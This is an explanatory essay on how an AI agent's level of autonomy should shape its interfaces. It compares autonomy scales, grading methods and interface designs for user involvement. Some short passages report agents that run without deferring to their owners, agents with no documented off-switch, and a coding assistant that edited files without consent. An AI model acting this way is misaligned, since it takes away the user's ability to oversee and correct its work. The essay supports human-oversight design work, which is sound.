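# How an AI agent's level of autonomy should shape its interfaces, protocols and interaction design

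## Agents, users and the five levels of autonomy

An AI agent is a software system built around one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment through tools. It might search the web, edit files, run code or fill in forms for the user who issued the request. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. Some agents act only when the user calls on them, while others work alone for a long time and return a finished product. In between, the user may share the work, answer the agent's questions or approve its riskier steps. The user has a different job in each arrangement, and the screens, buttons and messages that suit one job may be useless for another.

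Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, when they were working with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

### Agents, tools, users, plans and traces

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require independence, but Feng and colleagues define an agent more loosely, as any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and acts in an environment. Their definition suits a study of autonomy because it leaves the degree of independence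 open, but it also covers products that other definitions would exclude. For example, a coding assistant that only completes the line a programmer is typing counts as an agent at the lowest level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, borrows the five user roles to measure autonomy but includes only systems at level 2 or above, so it would exclude this assistant.

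A tool is a function the agent can call to fetch information or change something, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a program that writes to a database. The environment is where those calls take effect, for example a computer with its files, browser and terminal.

Feng and colleagues count only the party that makes the initial request as the user, and that party can be a person or another agent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes part of it to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a clarifying question, the roles don't change, because it did not make the initial request. An agent that checks every step with its user has low autonomy even when that user is another agent and no person is watching, so a low level guarantees human oversight only when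 the user is a person.

A user follows the work mainly through a plan and a trace. The plan is the list of intended steps, which an agent or user writes before or during the work. The trace is a record the user can inspect of the agent's steps, stated reasons, tool calls and screenshots. (Feng and colleagues use the terms "plan of action" and "activity logs".) The plan gives the user a chance to object to a step before the agent takes it, while the trace shows only steps already taken.

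### Autonomy, agency and capability

Writers on AI often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. Feng and colleagues separate them because a developer can change one without changing the other. They define agency as an agent's capacity to form and carry out intended actions, a capacity that depends largely on its tools. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action, and leave aside whether software can truly intend anything.

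An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it cannot do things like browse the web. But its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do next has more agency than the calculator agent but less autonomy.

The level of autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. The calculator agent runs by itself but needs very little oversight. Agency and autonomy do interact in the interface, however. When a developer gives an agent a tool that can alter a database, the agent's level may not change, but Feng and colleagues point out that there are more situations in which it may have to seek the user's approval.

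A third property is capability, or how well an agent performs tasks, as measured by tests of whether it succeeds. Developers can require a model with excellent test scores to consult its user before every action, and they can let a much weaker one run alone on a simple task with clear limits. People disagree about how separate capability and autonomy are in practice, since an agent that fails often will need its user often, even if its developers meant it to work alone.

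An agent's autonomy is defined by its design, so it does not change with how a particular user behaves. If developers design an agent to ask for advice at several points and the user leaves without answering, the agent does not become more autonomous, whether it waits or guesses the answer.

### The five levels

Feng and colleagues sort agents only by the user's role when interacting with them. The table lists the five roles. In the table, "takeover" means that the user takes direct control of work the agent was doing.

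| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | The user's controls | When the agent makes contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user; the agent does subtasks on request | Invocation or approval before any action by the agent; ownership of the whole workflow | When the user calls on it, or to offer a suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Both, on a plan that either can edit | Both, often in parallel | Direct edits to the plan and to the agent's work; takeover at any time, and handing back; a shared view of progress | Often, about progress, obstacles and who does what |
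| 3. Consultant | The agent, which revises the plan on request | Mostly the agent | Comments and requests for changes; pausing and rerunning steps; possibly no takeover | When it wants expertise or preferences, or lacks something only the user has |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which displays the plan for information only | The agent | Allowing or refusing an action; conditions, set in advance, for when the agent must ask | Only when it cannot go on alone or wants to take a consequential action |
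| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Reading the activity log; an emergency off-switch | Never during the work |

Feng and colleagues use the same request at all five levels to show that an agent's autonomy can change while everything else stays the same. In each case, the agent is a frontier model that can operate a graphical interface and has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It works on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The user wants help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

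At level 1 the user does the research. They decide what to look at first and open a search engine. The agent suggests queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and later completes lines of code while the user charts a dataset.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves. If the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts citing nonexistent references, the user can take over.

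The level 3 agent proposes a plan that starts with a broad literature review and ends with quantitative data. The user asks to see the research questions before the agent turns to the data, and the agent revises the plan. As it works, the agent asks which areas deserve deeper reading. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but cannot take control.

At level 4, the user specifies in advance which events need approval, such as any login screen. The agent chooses datasets on its own, interrupts the user when it needs a password or an access key, and asks the user to confirm that a casual document in bullet points is acceptable before writing it.

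At level 5, the user submits the request and gets back a finished report with code analysis and figures. The agent changes its own plan whenever it meets an obstacle. While it works, the user can only read the log or shut everything down.

The format of the final report shows the difference between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 agent would ask the user to describe what they want from the report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user only to approve or reject it. The example doesn't quite fit Feng and colleagues' definition, in which a level 4 agent interacts with its user only to resolve blockers, because an agent that has a format ready isn't blocked. Either the choice of format counts as a consequential action, or the agent is briefly operating at level 3.

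A request for approval does not identify a level by itself. Even an agent at level 1 must wait for the user's consent before carrying out a suggestion it volunteers. The difference is who made the plan. An operator chose the sequence of steps and so knows why this one comes next. The approver can be shown the same button but needs far more explanation beside it, because the agent devised the sequence.

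Feng and colleagues also placed some existing systems on the scale, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, at level 2. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles research reports, is at level 3, and the software-engineering agent Devin is at level 4. Their only level 5 examples were the research systems Voyager, which explores the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates scientific studies.

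### Older scales of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Fully autonomous machines could not yet do such demanding work, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy, and developed a scale of ten levels. The scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, as Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and was never intended to guide designers.

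In the condensed form that later writers usually reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1. It presents every option at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the human. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

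Much of this scale concerns communication. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ in who decides whether the person is told about an action.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), who reject ranked levels as a basis for design, point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the condensed list leaves out a good deal. The original table ran to three pages and set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. These functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the human about it. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole activities, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

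The older scale rates a single decision, while the five user roles describe a whole task. In the level 4 version of the running example, the agent picks its datasets without asking, which is level 7 or higher on the older scale, and later asks the user to approve a report format, which is level 5. A single run under one user role therefore moves up and down the ten levels from step to step. None of the five roles corresponds to the timed veto at level 6 of the older scale, though a designer might well want it for actions that don't justify a full stop but that the user should still be told about.

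*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each. A research agent could gather articles by itself, summarise them along lines the user sets, and leave the user to decide what the evidence supports. Its interface has to be built around the fact that the user comes in late, at the decision, with no first-hand knowledge of the material. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would obscure this. The paper also argues for choosing levels carefully because automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

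### What the user has to know

A person who has handed the gathering and analysis of information to an agent still has a job that depends on knowing how the agent's work is going. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this knowledge the supervisor's situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as the perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee, adopts her definition.

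In the running example, perception for a user at level 4 might mean noticing that the agent has skipped several articles it could not open. Comprehension is understanding that the evidence now comes mostly from free sources. Projection is foreseeing that the report will favor those sources too unless somebody supplies a password. A trace that lists every step helps the user with perception, but they have to work out the other two themselves.

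The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. Their examples come from military operations and military aviation, so applying the finding to a person supervising a research agent relies partly on analogy. Lassiter and Bent report more direct evidence from Shome and colleagues (2026). People using agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

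How much a person needs to know depends on what they are responsible for. Under Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, each member of a team should have the awareness that their own responsibilities require, and knowledge doesn't help if the member who needs it lacks it, even if another member has it. Each autonomy level gives the user different responsibilities, so it also changes what the user needs to know. An operator must know the task in detail but needs to know little about the agent's intentions, since it has few. When the agent requests approval, an approver must understand how the action fits into the agent's plan. An observer mainly needs to recognise when to use the off-switch.

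If the agent changes course while it works, a good briefing at the start will not be enough for any of these users. Zhang (2026) argues that people and AI then have to maintain their alignment continuously, as plans unfold and priorities shift, and cannot secure it by agreeing on an output. The interface has to supply the information for this when the user is a person. If the user is another agent, there may be no screen, so a protocol (an agreed format and order for messages) has to supply it instead. If the level of autonomy determines what the user must do, what must the interface and the messages provide so that the user can do it?

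## Whether autonomy is a design choice that can be ranked

Asking what each level of autonomy requires of an interface assumes that developers can choose an agent's level and that the levels come in an order. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose, and largely take the order for granted. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.
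2. Developers can vary that extent while the model, the tools and the environment stay the same.
3. The user's role determines which controls and displays the user needs.
4. So developers should choose a level deliberately and design for it, and not let autonomy rise by default as models improve.

### Testing the premises

The claim that autonomy is a design decision depends largely on how Feng and colleagues define autonomy. They adapt their definition from robotics, where autonomy commonly means the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. They define it instead by how an agent is designed to operate, which makes the claim true almost by definition. Anyone who keeps the older meaning will regard autonomy as a kind of capability and won't be persuaded by the rest of the argument. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from self-government and favors a three-level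 scale that Zeigler published in 1990, because it allows for an agent that develops its own objectives. An approval button has little bearing on whether an agent can do that. But definitions should be judged by their usefulness, and Feng and colleagues' definition is useful because it picks out something that developers control and users notice.

Whether an agent's autonomy can change while everything else stays the same is a factual question. Feng and colleagues describe how an agent with one model and one set of tools would handle a request for research on the American economy at all five levels of autonomy. Their example shows that the idea is coherent, but it is a set of sketches, not five working agents. A commercial product gives better evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* grades Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending largely on its permission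 mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. In plan mode, it is much like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, it plans and takes many steps with different tools before returning to the user. The user can switch between these settings without changing the model.

Lowering an agent's autonomy is easier than raising it, because a developer can make any agent stop before every action but cannot make a weak agent finish a hard task alone. Morris and colleagues (2023) say in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which one designers should use. Even a weak agent can run alone on a simple task, so the highest level of autonomy an agent can handle depends on the task as well as the model.

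The middle levels are harder to choose freely. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels to regulated settings such as public administration, and distinguishes a checkpoint, which pauses the agent at a fixed step whatever it has produced, from an escalation, in which the agent itself decides to stop. Any agent can have checkpoints, but escalation works only if the agent can tell when a task exceeds its competence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, run shell commands and manage files on their own, but seemed unable to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. A developer could instruct such an agent to consult its user and build the controls for level 3, but the agent would often run as if it were at level 5 because it would miss the occasions for asking. Levels 3 and 4 are therefore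 a free choice only if the agent is capable enough to ask at the right moment, or if the developer relies on fixed checkpoints.

Safin and Balta also warn against setting autonomy without regard to agency. When an agent works alone, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should have tools that can do less damage. They are comfortable with an agent that scans new legislation unsupervised and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but see far higher barriers to one that files contracts unsupervised. Their warning is consistent with Feng and colleagues, who claim that the combinations are possible but not that they are all wise. Safin and Balta sketch the trade-off as a set of curves that aren't based on data.

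The premise that the user's role determines the interface is true partly because controls define the roles. A user who cannot edit the plan or take over the work, for example, is not a collaborator. The premise is still useful because it tells developers which controls each role needs and lets critics point out when one is missing. But two users in the same role can need very different screens, as when one approves draft emails and the other approves bank transfers. Safin and Balta point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool, not on whether a person approved it.

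### What rival scales rank

Several other scales also run from little or no autonomy to full autonomy, but their numbers aren't interchangeable because they rank different things. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much control the model has over the flow of a program. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, builds on the levels used for self-driving vehicles and ranks agents by how far they decide independently of a human teammate, including which of the two can hand over control or override the other.

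| Scale | What rises | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent's independence of its user | The user operates the agent | The user observes and has only an off-switch |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's part in the interaction, as capability allows | No AI | A fully autonomous agent that knows when to consult people |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over program flow | The program just prints the model's output | The model writes and runs new code |
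| Mirsky | The agent's freedom to decide without a human | A fixed sequence of actions | Full autonomy in all conditions |

Even the shared vocabulary is misleading, because Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's. In the Morris scale, a "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and this level ranks below "collaborator". In the Feng scale, the consultant is a person whom the agent calls on, and this level ranks above "collaborator".

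The top levels differ in substance because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent knows when to consult humans. An assistant that books travel by itself but checks before buying a nonrefundable ticket could be at their highest level, whereas Feng and colleagues would put it at level 4. In 2023 Morris and colleagues described autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked, and thought such assistants would probably need general ability in the top two of the paper's five grades. By the end of 2025 the Index had already graded some products at level 5 on the Feng scale. These assessments are compatible because an agent that never consults anyone is much easier to build than one that knows when it should.

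Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their levels with fragments of code. At the lowest level, the program prints whatever the model returns. At the next, the model's output determines which of two branches the program follows. Then the model picks a tool and supplies its inputs, and above that it controls a loop, determining whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it creates new code and executes it. They say that user input and developer-written code both decrease as the level rises. But the two don't always decrease together. The unsupervised calculator agent needs almost no user input, yet its developer may have written nearly the whole program. A coding agent that waits for permission before running each script it writes needs frequent user input, even though its developer may have written little of the code it runs.

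This affects their conclusion that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The scale puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top, which would include coding agents that ask for approval every time. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. They base their case that risk rises with autonomy on product claims and earlier research, sorted by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, rather than on a count of harms at each level. The scale's one good use for interface designers is to suggest how much a trace must explain, since a branching program follows one of two known paths, while a model that controls a loop can follow a path no developer specified.

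Mirsky's scale deals most directly with control. A level 3 agent, such as a surgical robot that sutures a wound, decides when to hand control back to the surgeon. A level 4 agent has continuous autonomy, but a person can override it, as supervisors can with a warehouse robot. Mirsky also argues that artificial agents should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to cross a road when a car is coming. The five user roles don't distinguish agents that always obey from agents that may refuse. A person can be the operator of either kind, but if the agent may refuse, the interface has to show when it has refused and why.

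### Whether levels are the right basis for design

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions, not opposite ends of one line, and says that designers should often aim for a lot of both. For example, a phone camera adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for shaky hands, but the photographer still sees a live preview, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has picked a bush instead of the person behind it.

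Shneiderman uses pain relief for hospital patients to illustrate the four combinations of high and low automation and human control. A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets doses from body sensors has more automation, but the sensors cannot assess the pain the patient feels. A device that gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent overdoses, has low automation and high control. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger and uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, while a control center monitors hundreds of pumps. This combination does not suit every task, because airbags have to act too fast for human control and people learning the piano want to play it themselves.

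Much of this doesn't affect the user roles. Feng and colleagues would presumably put the camera at level 1, since the photographer directs everything, however much computation goes into each picture. The objection is stronger at higher levels. At level 3 the user may lose the ability to take over, and at level 5 they lose everything but the off-switch. Yet an agent can work alone for longer without its developers removing any of these controls. The scale combines what the agent needs from its user with what the user can do to the agent, but developers can set these separately.

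A control must also be usable in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react. A stop button would give the trader high control only in theory. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a subject for future research, so placing a system on the diagram still takes judgment.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject the idea of levels more thoroughly. The myths, as listed on a University of Colorado Boulder page, include the beliefs that autonomy is one-dimensional, that its levels are clearly separate, and that full autonomy makes human collaboration unnecessary. Bradshaw and colleagues also distinguish self-sufficiency (managing without help) from self-directedness (freedom to decide what to do). A level 4 agent stuck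 at a login screen is self-directed but not self-sufficient. A strong model that must consult its user before every step is closer to the opposite.

Johnson and colleagues would start the design from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other. At every level of autonomy in the research example, the agent can read far more than the user, but the user has the passwords and may know which sources are unreliable. A designer who starts from these dependencies will build a way for the agent to report a paywall and a way for the user to respond, both of which a designer who starts from level 5 will leave out.

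Shneiderman quotes a "law" from the roboticist Robin Murphy that makes this objection matter in practice. According to Murphy, any robotic system will fall short of its target level of autonomy, and this will create or worsen a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem. If software agents behave similarly, a developer who designs for exactly one level leaves out the controls people will need when the agent doesn't reach it. Developers therefore have a good reason to also build the controls for at least the next level down.

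Defenders of levels can reply that a level is shorthand for a set of dependencies. A buyer or an auditor can learn from the label "consultant" roughly who relies on whom, and autonomy certificates, which would state an agent's maximum level, depend on such shorthand. This is a persuasive case for levels as labels, but it implies that detailed design has to start from something more specific. The critics disagree about what that should be. Johnson and colleagues want machines to function more like teammates, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should support people who remain in charge.

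Data on human performance could help settle the matter, but little exists. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, introducing a journal's special issue on levels of automation, noted complaints that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes or address the right design question. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning recall a 1985 criticism that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed large amounts of performance data, calibrated to each new design. Without such data, nobody can predict from the level alone that one interface will work better than another. An analysis of interdependence would need similar data to predict performance.

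### One agent at several levels

Designers can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different parts of its work, as with the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) sketches an agent that helps older people find health information and has a separate range of autonomy at each of five stages. The agent might wait for the person to ask a question, choose sources on its own from their past searches, and then show the top results without summarising them.

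An older classification by Michael Lewis, which An describes, shows why such differences make ranking difficult. It divides working with a computer into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, planning, executing, perceiving the result, interpreting it and evaluating it. An email filter that picks out important messages automates the last three. An "adaptive" agent that learns a person's habits and acts on them automates intention, planning and execution. These sets of stages don't overlap, so neither agent is more autonomous unless somebody decides how much planning should count compared with evaluating. A price-comparison agent that automates everything from planning onwards clearly ranks above the email filter, because it covers the filter's three stages and two more. It doesn't clearly rank above the adaptive agent, because only the adaptive agent automates forming an intention.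 The classification therefore gives a partial order, in which some pairs of agents can't be ranked.

The five user roles avoid the problem because they depend only on who leads the work overall. Even so, communication between user and agent may not rise or fall steadily with the level. Feng and colleagues expect it to be most frequent at level 2, so an operator may hear less from the agent than a collaborator does. A sensible response is to assign a level to each step, as Safin and Balta do when they say that inserting a checkpoint moves an agent towards level 4 at that step and removing it moves the agent towards level 5. The agent as a whole then has a range of levels. Someone judging risk cares most about the maximum, while an interface designer needs the level of each step.

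### A hard case: the agent that never asks

Suppose the research agent works on its report for two hours without contacting the user. The user, reading the trace, notices that the agent is relying on news articles and tells it to use government datasets instead, which it does. The agent never asks anything, but the user can interrupt and redirect it at any time.

This agent is at level 5 if judged by what it needs from the user, but at level 3 if judged by the controls it gives the user, or level 2 if the user can also edit its work and take over. It doesn't fit level 4 because it never asks for help, even when it hits an obstacle. The agent is hard to place because Feng and colleagues define a level 5 agent as one that "does not require, and comes with no means for, user involvement", and this agent doesn't require user involvement but does provide means for it.

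Frameworks that adopted the scale already differ on what the level 5 user can do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, says that this user can only monitor, which excludes this agent. Safin and Balta include it, because they write that the user "monitors and can intervene". An auditor and a developer could therefore give the same agent different grades and both cite Feng and colleagues. Mirsky's scale clearly places it at level 4, as an agent with continuous autonomy that a person can override.

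One reason to withhold the means of intervening, Feng and colleagues suggest, is that a user who can't follow complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Another is security, since an attacker could exploit a channel for new instructions. These reasons might justify locking the user out of some systems, but they don't apply to every agent that can finish without help. In the running example, a complete lockout isn't possible because the user shares the computer with the agent and can always close its browser or edit its notes.

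It is clearer to describe such an agent separately by what it needs from the user and by what the user can do to it. At levels 1 to 4, the agent needs the user and the user has a way to respond. At level 5, as Feng and colleagues define it, the agent does not need the user and the user has no way to intervene. In the hard case, the agent does not need the user but the user can still intervene, so the interface should combine an observer's display with a consultant's controls. An agent that needs a user who has no way to respond, such as one waiting for a password that nobody can supply, is faulty.

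### Assisted evaluation

If autonomy is separate from capability, a test of task success alone cannot measure it. Reading an agent's code would reveal some of its design, but Feng and colleagues note that it would miss how the agent and user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator picks a benchmark and a threshold for success, T, such as a percentage of tasks completed.
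2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with the kind of help an approver gives, such as allowing or refusing actions. The helper keeps a record of everything they do.
4. If it still falls short, the helper gives more help in each round, moving next to a consultant's advice and preferences, until the agent reaches T.
5. The evaluator uses the record from the successful round to assign a level.

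An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, which takes a lot of work. The evaluator can instead start at the level they expect, then give less help if the agent passes and more if it fails. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea and report no trials of it.

However, the result depends heavily on capability. For example, a hypothetical agent might complete 75% of tasks alone, 82% with approvals and 93% with advice. With no change to its design, it would be at level 5 if T is 70%, level 4 if T is 80% and level 3 if T is 90%. A more expert helper or an easier benchmark could also change its level.

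The test can misjudge an agent's intended level in both directions. Developers may design an agent to discuss its plan with the user but carry on after a minute if nobody answers. Nobody answers in the first round, so if the agent succeeds, the evaluator records level 5 for an agent designed for level 2. An agent that waits indefinitely would fail that round, so the test would judge it better. A weak agent built to run alone, with no way to accept input, also fails the first round, but the evaluator cannot help it without rebuilding it. The procedure also depends on the assumption that more help brings better results, although Feng and colleagues themselves say that a user's involvement can sometimes make the results worse.

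The assisted evaluation is meant to measure the involvement that an agent requests, which depends mostly on its design. But the procedure finds the minimum involvement that the agent needs in order to pass, which depends mostly on its capability. An evaluator could measure the designed level separately by making the user available from the start, recording what the agent asks for and listing the controls the user has. Comparing that level with the result of the assisted evaluation would show a developer whether the agent's design matches its ability. An agent designed for level 5 that passes only with a consultant's help gives its user too few controls for its ability. One designed for level 2 that could pass alone involves its user by design, perhaps because the user wants to learn.

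### How the AI Agent Index graded products

The Index used a much simpler method. It covered 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven of its authors read public documents and tried demonstrations where possible, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. Feng co-wrote the Index, so it isn't an independent check on the scale. A grade based on documents concerns the intended design, which is what the definition of autonomy refers to, but it cannot show whether an agent that is supposed to ask for help actually does so.

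The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It places business agents at levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are deployed, when an event such as a new email can trigger them without anyone present.

The paper's detailed findings are narrower. The grade for chat products describes three turn-based assistants, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and even their levels vary, from level 1 for an ordinary chat to levels 3 to 5 for a "deep research" mode. The chat category also includes Claude Code, which reaches level 4, and ChatGPT Agent, which the Index puts at levels 2 to 4. The paper names two browser agents that give users no way to be involved during a task, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use. The website lists Browser Use as a business agent, so Comet is the only one of its five browser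 agents that the paper names as having this limitation. The finding about deployed business agents that run without human involvement is based on six platforms.

The Index also found documented ways for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Four agents had no documented way to stop them, even though they could act autonomously. If the documentation is complete, these four lack even the off-switch that Feng and colleagues allow an observer.

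ChatGPT Agent accepts both simple questions and requests to act on a website through the same chat window. The Index warns that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential real-world actions. An interface that covers several levels of autonomy therefore has to show users which level a request will involve before the work begins.

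## Levels 1 and 2: help on request and shared plans

An ordinary request is least likely to trigger unexpected actions at level 1, where the agent changes nothing until the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion. The risk is higher at level 2, because the agent works on its own steps while the user works on theirs. At both levels the user does part of the job, so the interface has to show the agent's work without getting in the way of the user's.

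### Help on request

At level 1, the user does the planning, so they mainly need a quick way to call on the agent. The simplest is a keyboard shortcut or button that directs the agent to whatever the user is looking at. If the user selects a paragraph first, the agent can identify what "shorten this" refers to, and the user doesn't have to describe the document.

With inline suggestions, the user doesn't have to ask for help. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows a completion in grey at the cursor while the programmer types. The text enters the file only if the programmer presses a key to accept it, and disappears if they keep typing. A preview like this suits text because it shows the whole effect of accepting. It works less well for other actions. For example, someone previewing a command that deletes old files can read the command but may not know which files it will delete.

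Accepting a suggestion can also hand over more of the planning than the user intends. At level 1, the operator does the long-term planning and the agent may do short-term planning, but Feng and colleagues don't specify where one ends and the other begins. An agent that completes a line of code doesn't change the programmer's plan, but one that fills in a whole function has also chosen an algorithm. A programmer who accepts the function is accepting a small plan that the agent made.

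The agent can also start the exchange, for example by offering to fix an error, as long as it waits for the user's consent.

### When proactive offers help

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a programming assistant built on GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students used each version for up to half an hour on a small Python project. The first version responded only to chat messages and code comments. The second could also send messages and edit the code unprompted. The third added a visible cursor for the agent, a label showing what it was doing, and conversation threads attached to particular lines of code.

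The timing rules came from research suggesting that people mind interruptions less when their mental workload is low or they have just finished a subtask. The assistant could offer help after the student went 30 seconds without typing or moving the cursor, finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment or kept some code selected for 15 seconds. In each case, the model determined whether to respond. If the student ignored an offer that followed a pause, the assistant waited 30 seconds longer before the next one.

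The students understood the assistant's responses faster when it acted proactively than when they had to prompt it. But the second version disrupted their work, and they said it didn't show clearly when it was acting or on which code. The cursor, label and threads significantly reduced the disruption. Even so, some students felt they had lost their understanding of the code and worried about maintaining it.

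Both proactive versions went beyond level 1 because the assistant could write in the file without waiting for consent, for instance to document a finished function. The experiment can't show how much of the disruption came from these edits and how much from the messages.

Too many offers of help can put people off even when the offers are useful, and measuring only productivity would miss this. *Need Help?* (2024) compared proactive coding assistants with an ordinary chatbot in a controlled study. More frequent suggestions halved the share of participants who preferred the proactive assistant, despite productivity gains. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports that the share in this 65-person study fell from 90% to 47%.

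Professional developers also respond differently to offers of help at different moments. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 of them for five days and recorded 229 offers from an assistant in their usual programming software. They engaged with 52% of offers that came at a natural break, such as just after committing finished changes to the project. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as a follow-up to an edit they had just declined. Offers made at different moments also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

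A short delay before making a suggestion can also help. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites work by Al Awad and colleagues in which delaying code suggestions raised the share that programmers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. That share can rise simply because programmers see fewer unwanted suggestions, but that is also a benefit.

### Planning together

At level 2 the work starts from a plan that either party can edit, and two research systems show how this can be done. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, present an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, present a document editor for scientists with an agent built in. (Kevin Feng also led the work on the five levels.)

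In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator turns the user's request into a list of steps, first asking a question if the request is unclear. Each step has a title, details and the name of the helper agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator start again. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. The steps are in plain language because users would find program code harder to understand, even though code could express more complicated procedures.

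Mozannar and colleagues give an example of a problem that an editable plan lets the user catch. A user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger. The request is not ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to ask about it, but the user will spot the problem when reading the plan. Correcting it then takes a few words, while correcting it after the agent has finished could mean minutes or hours of wasted work.

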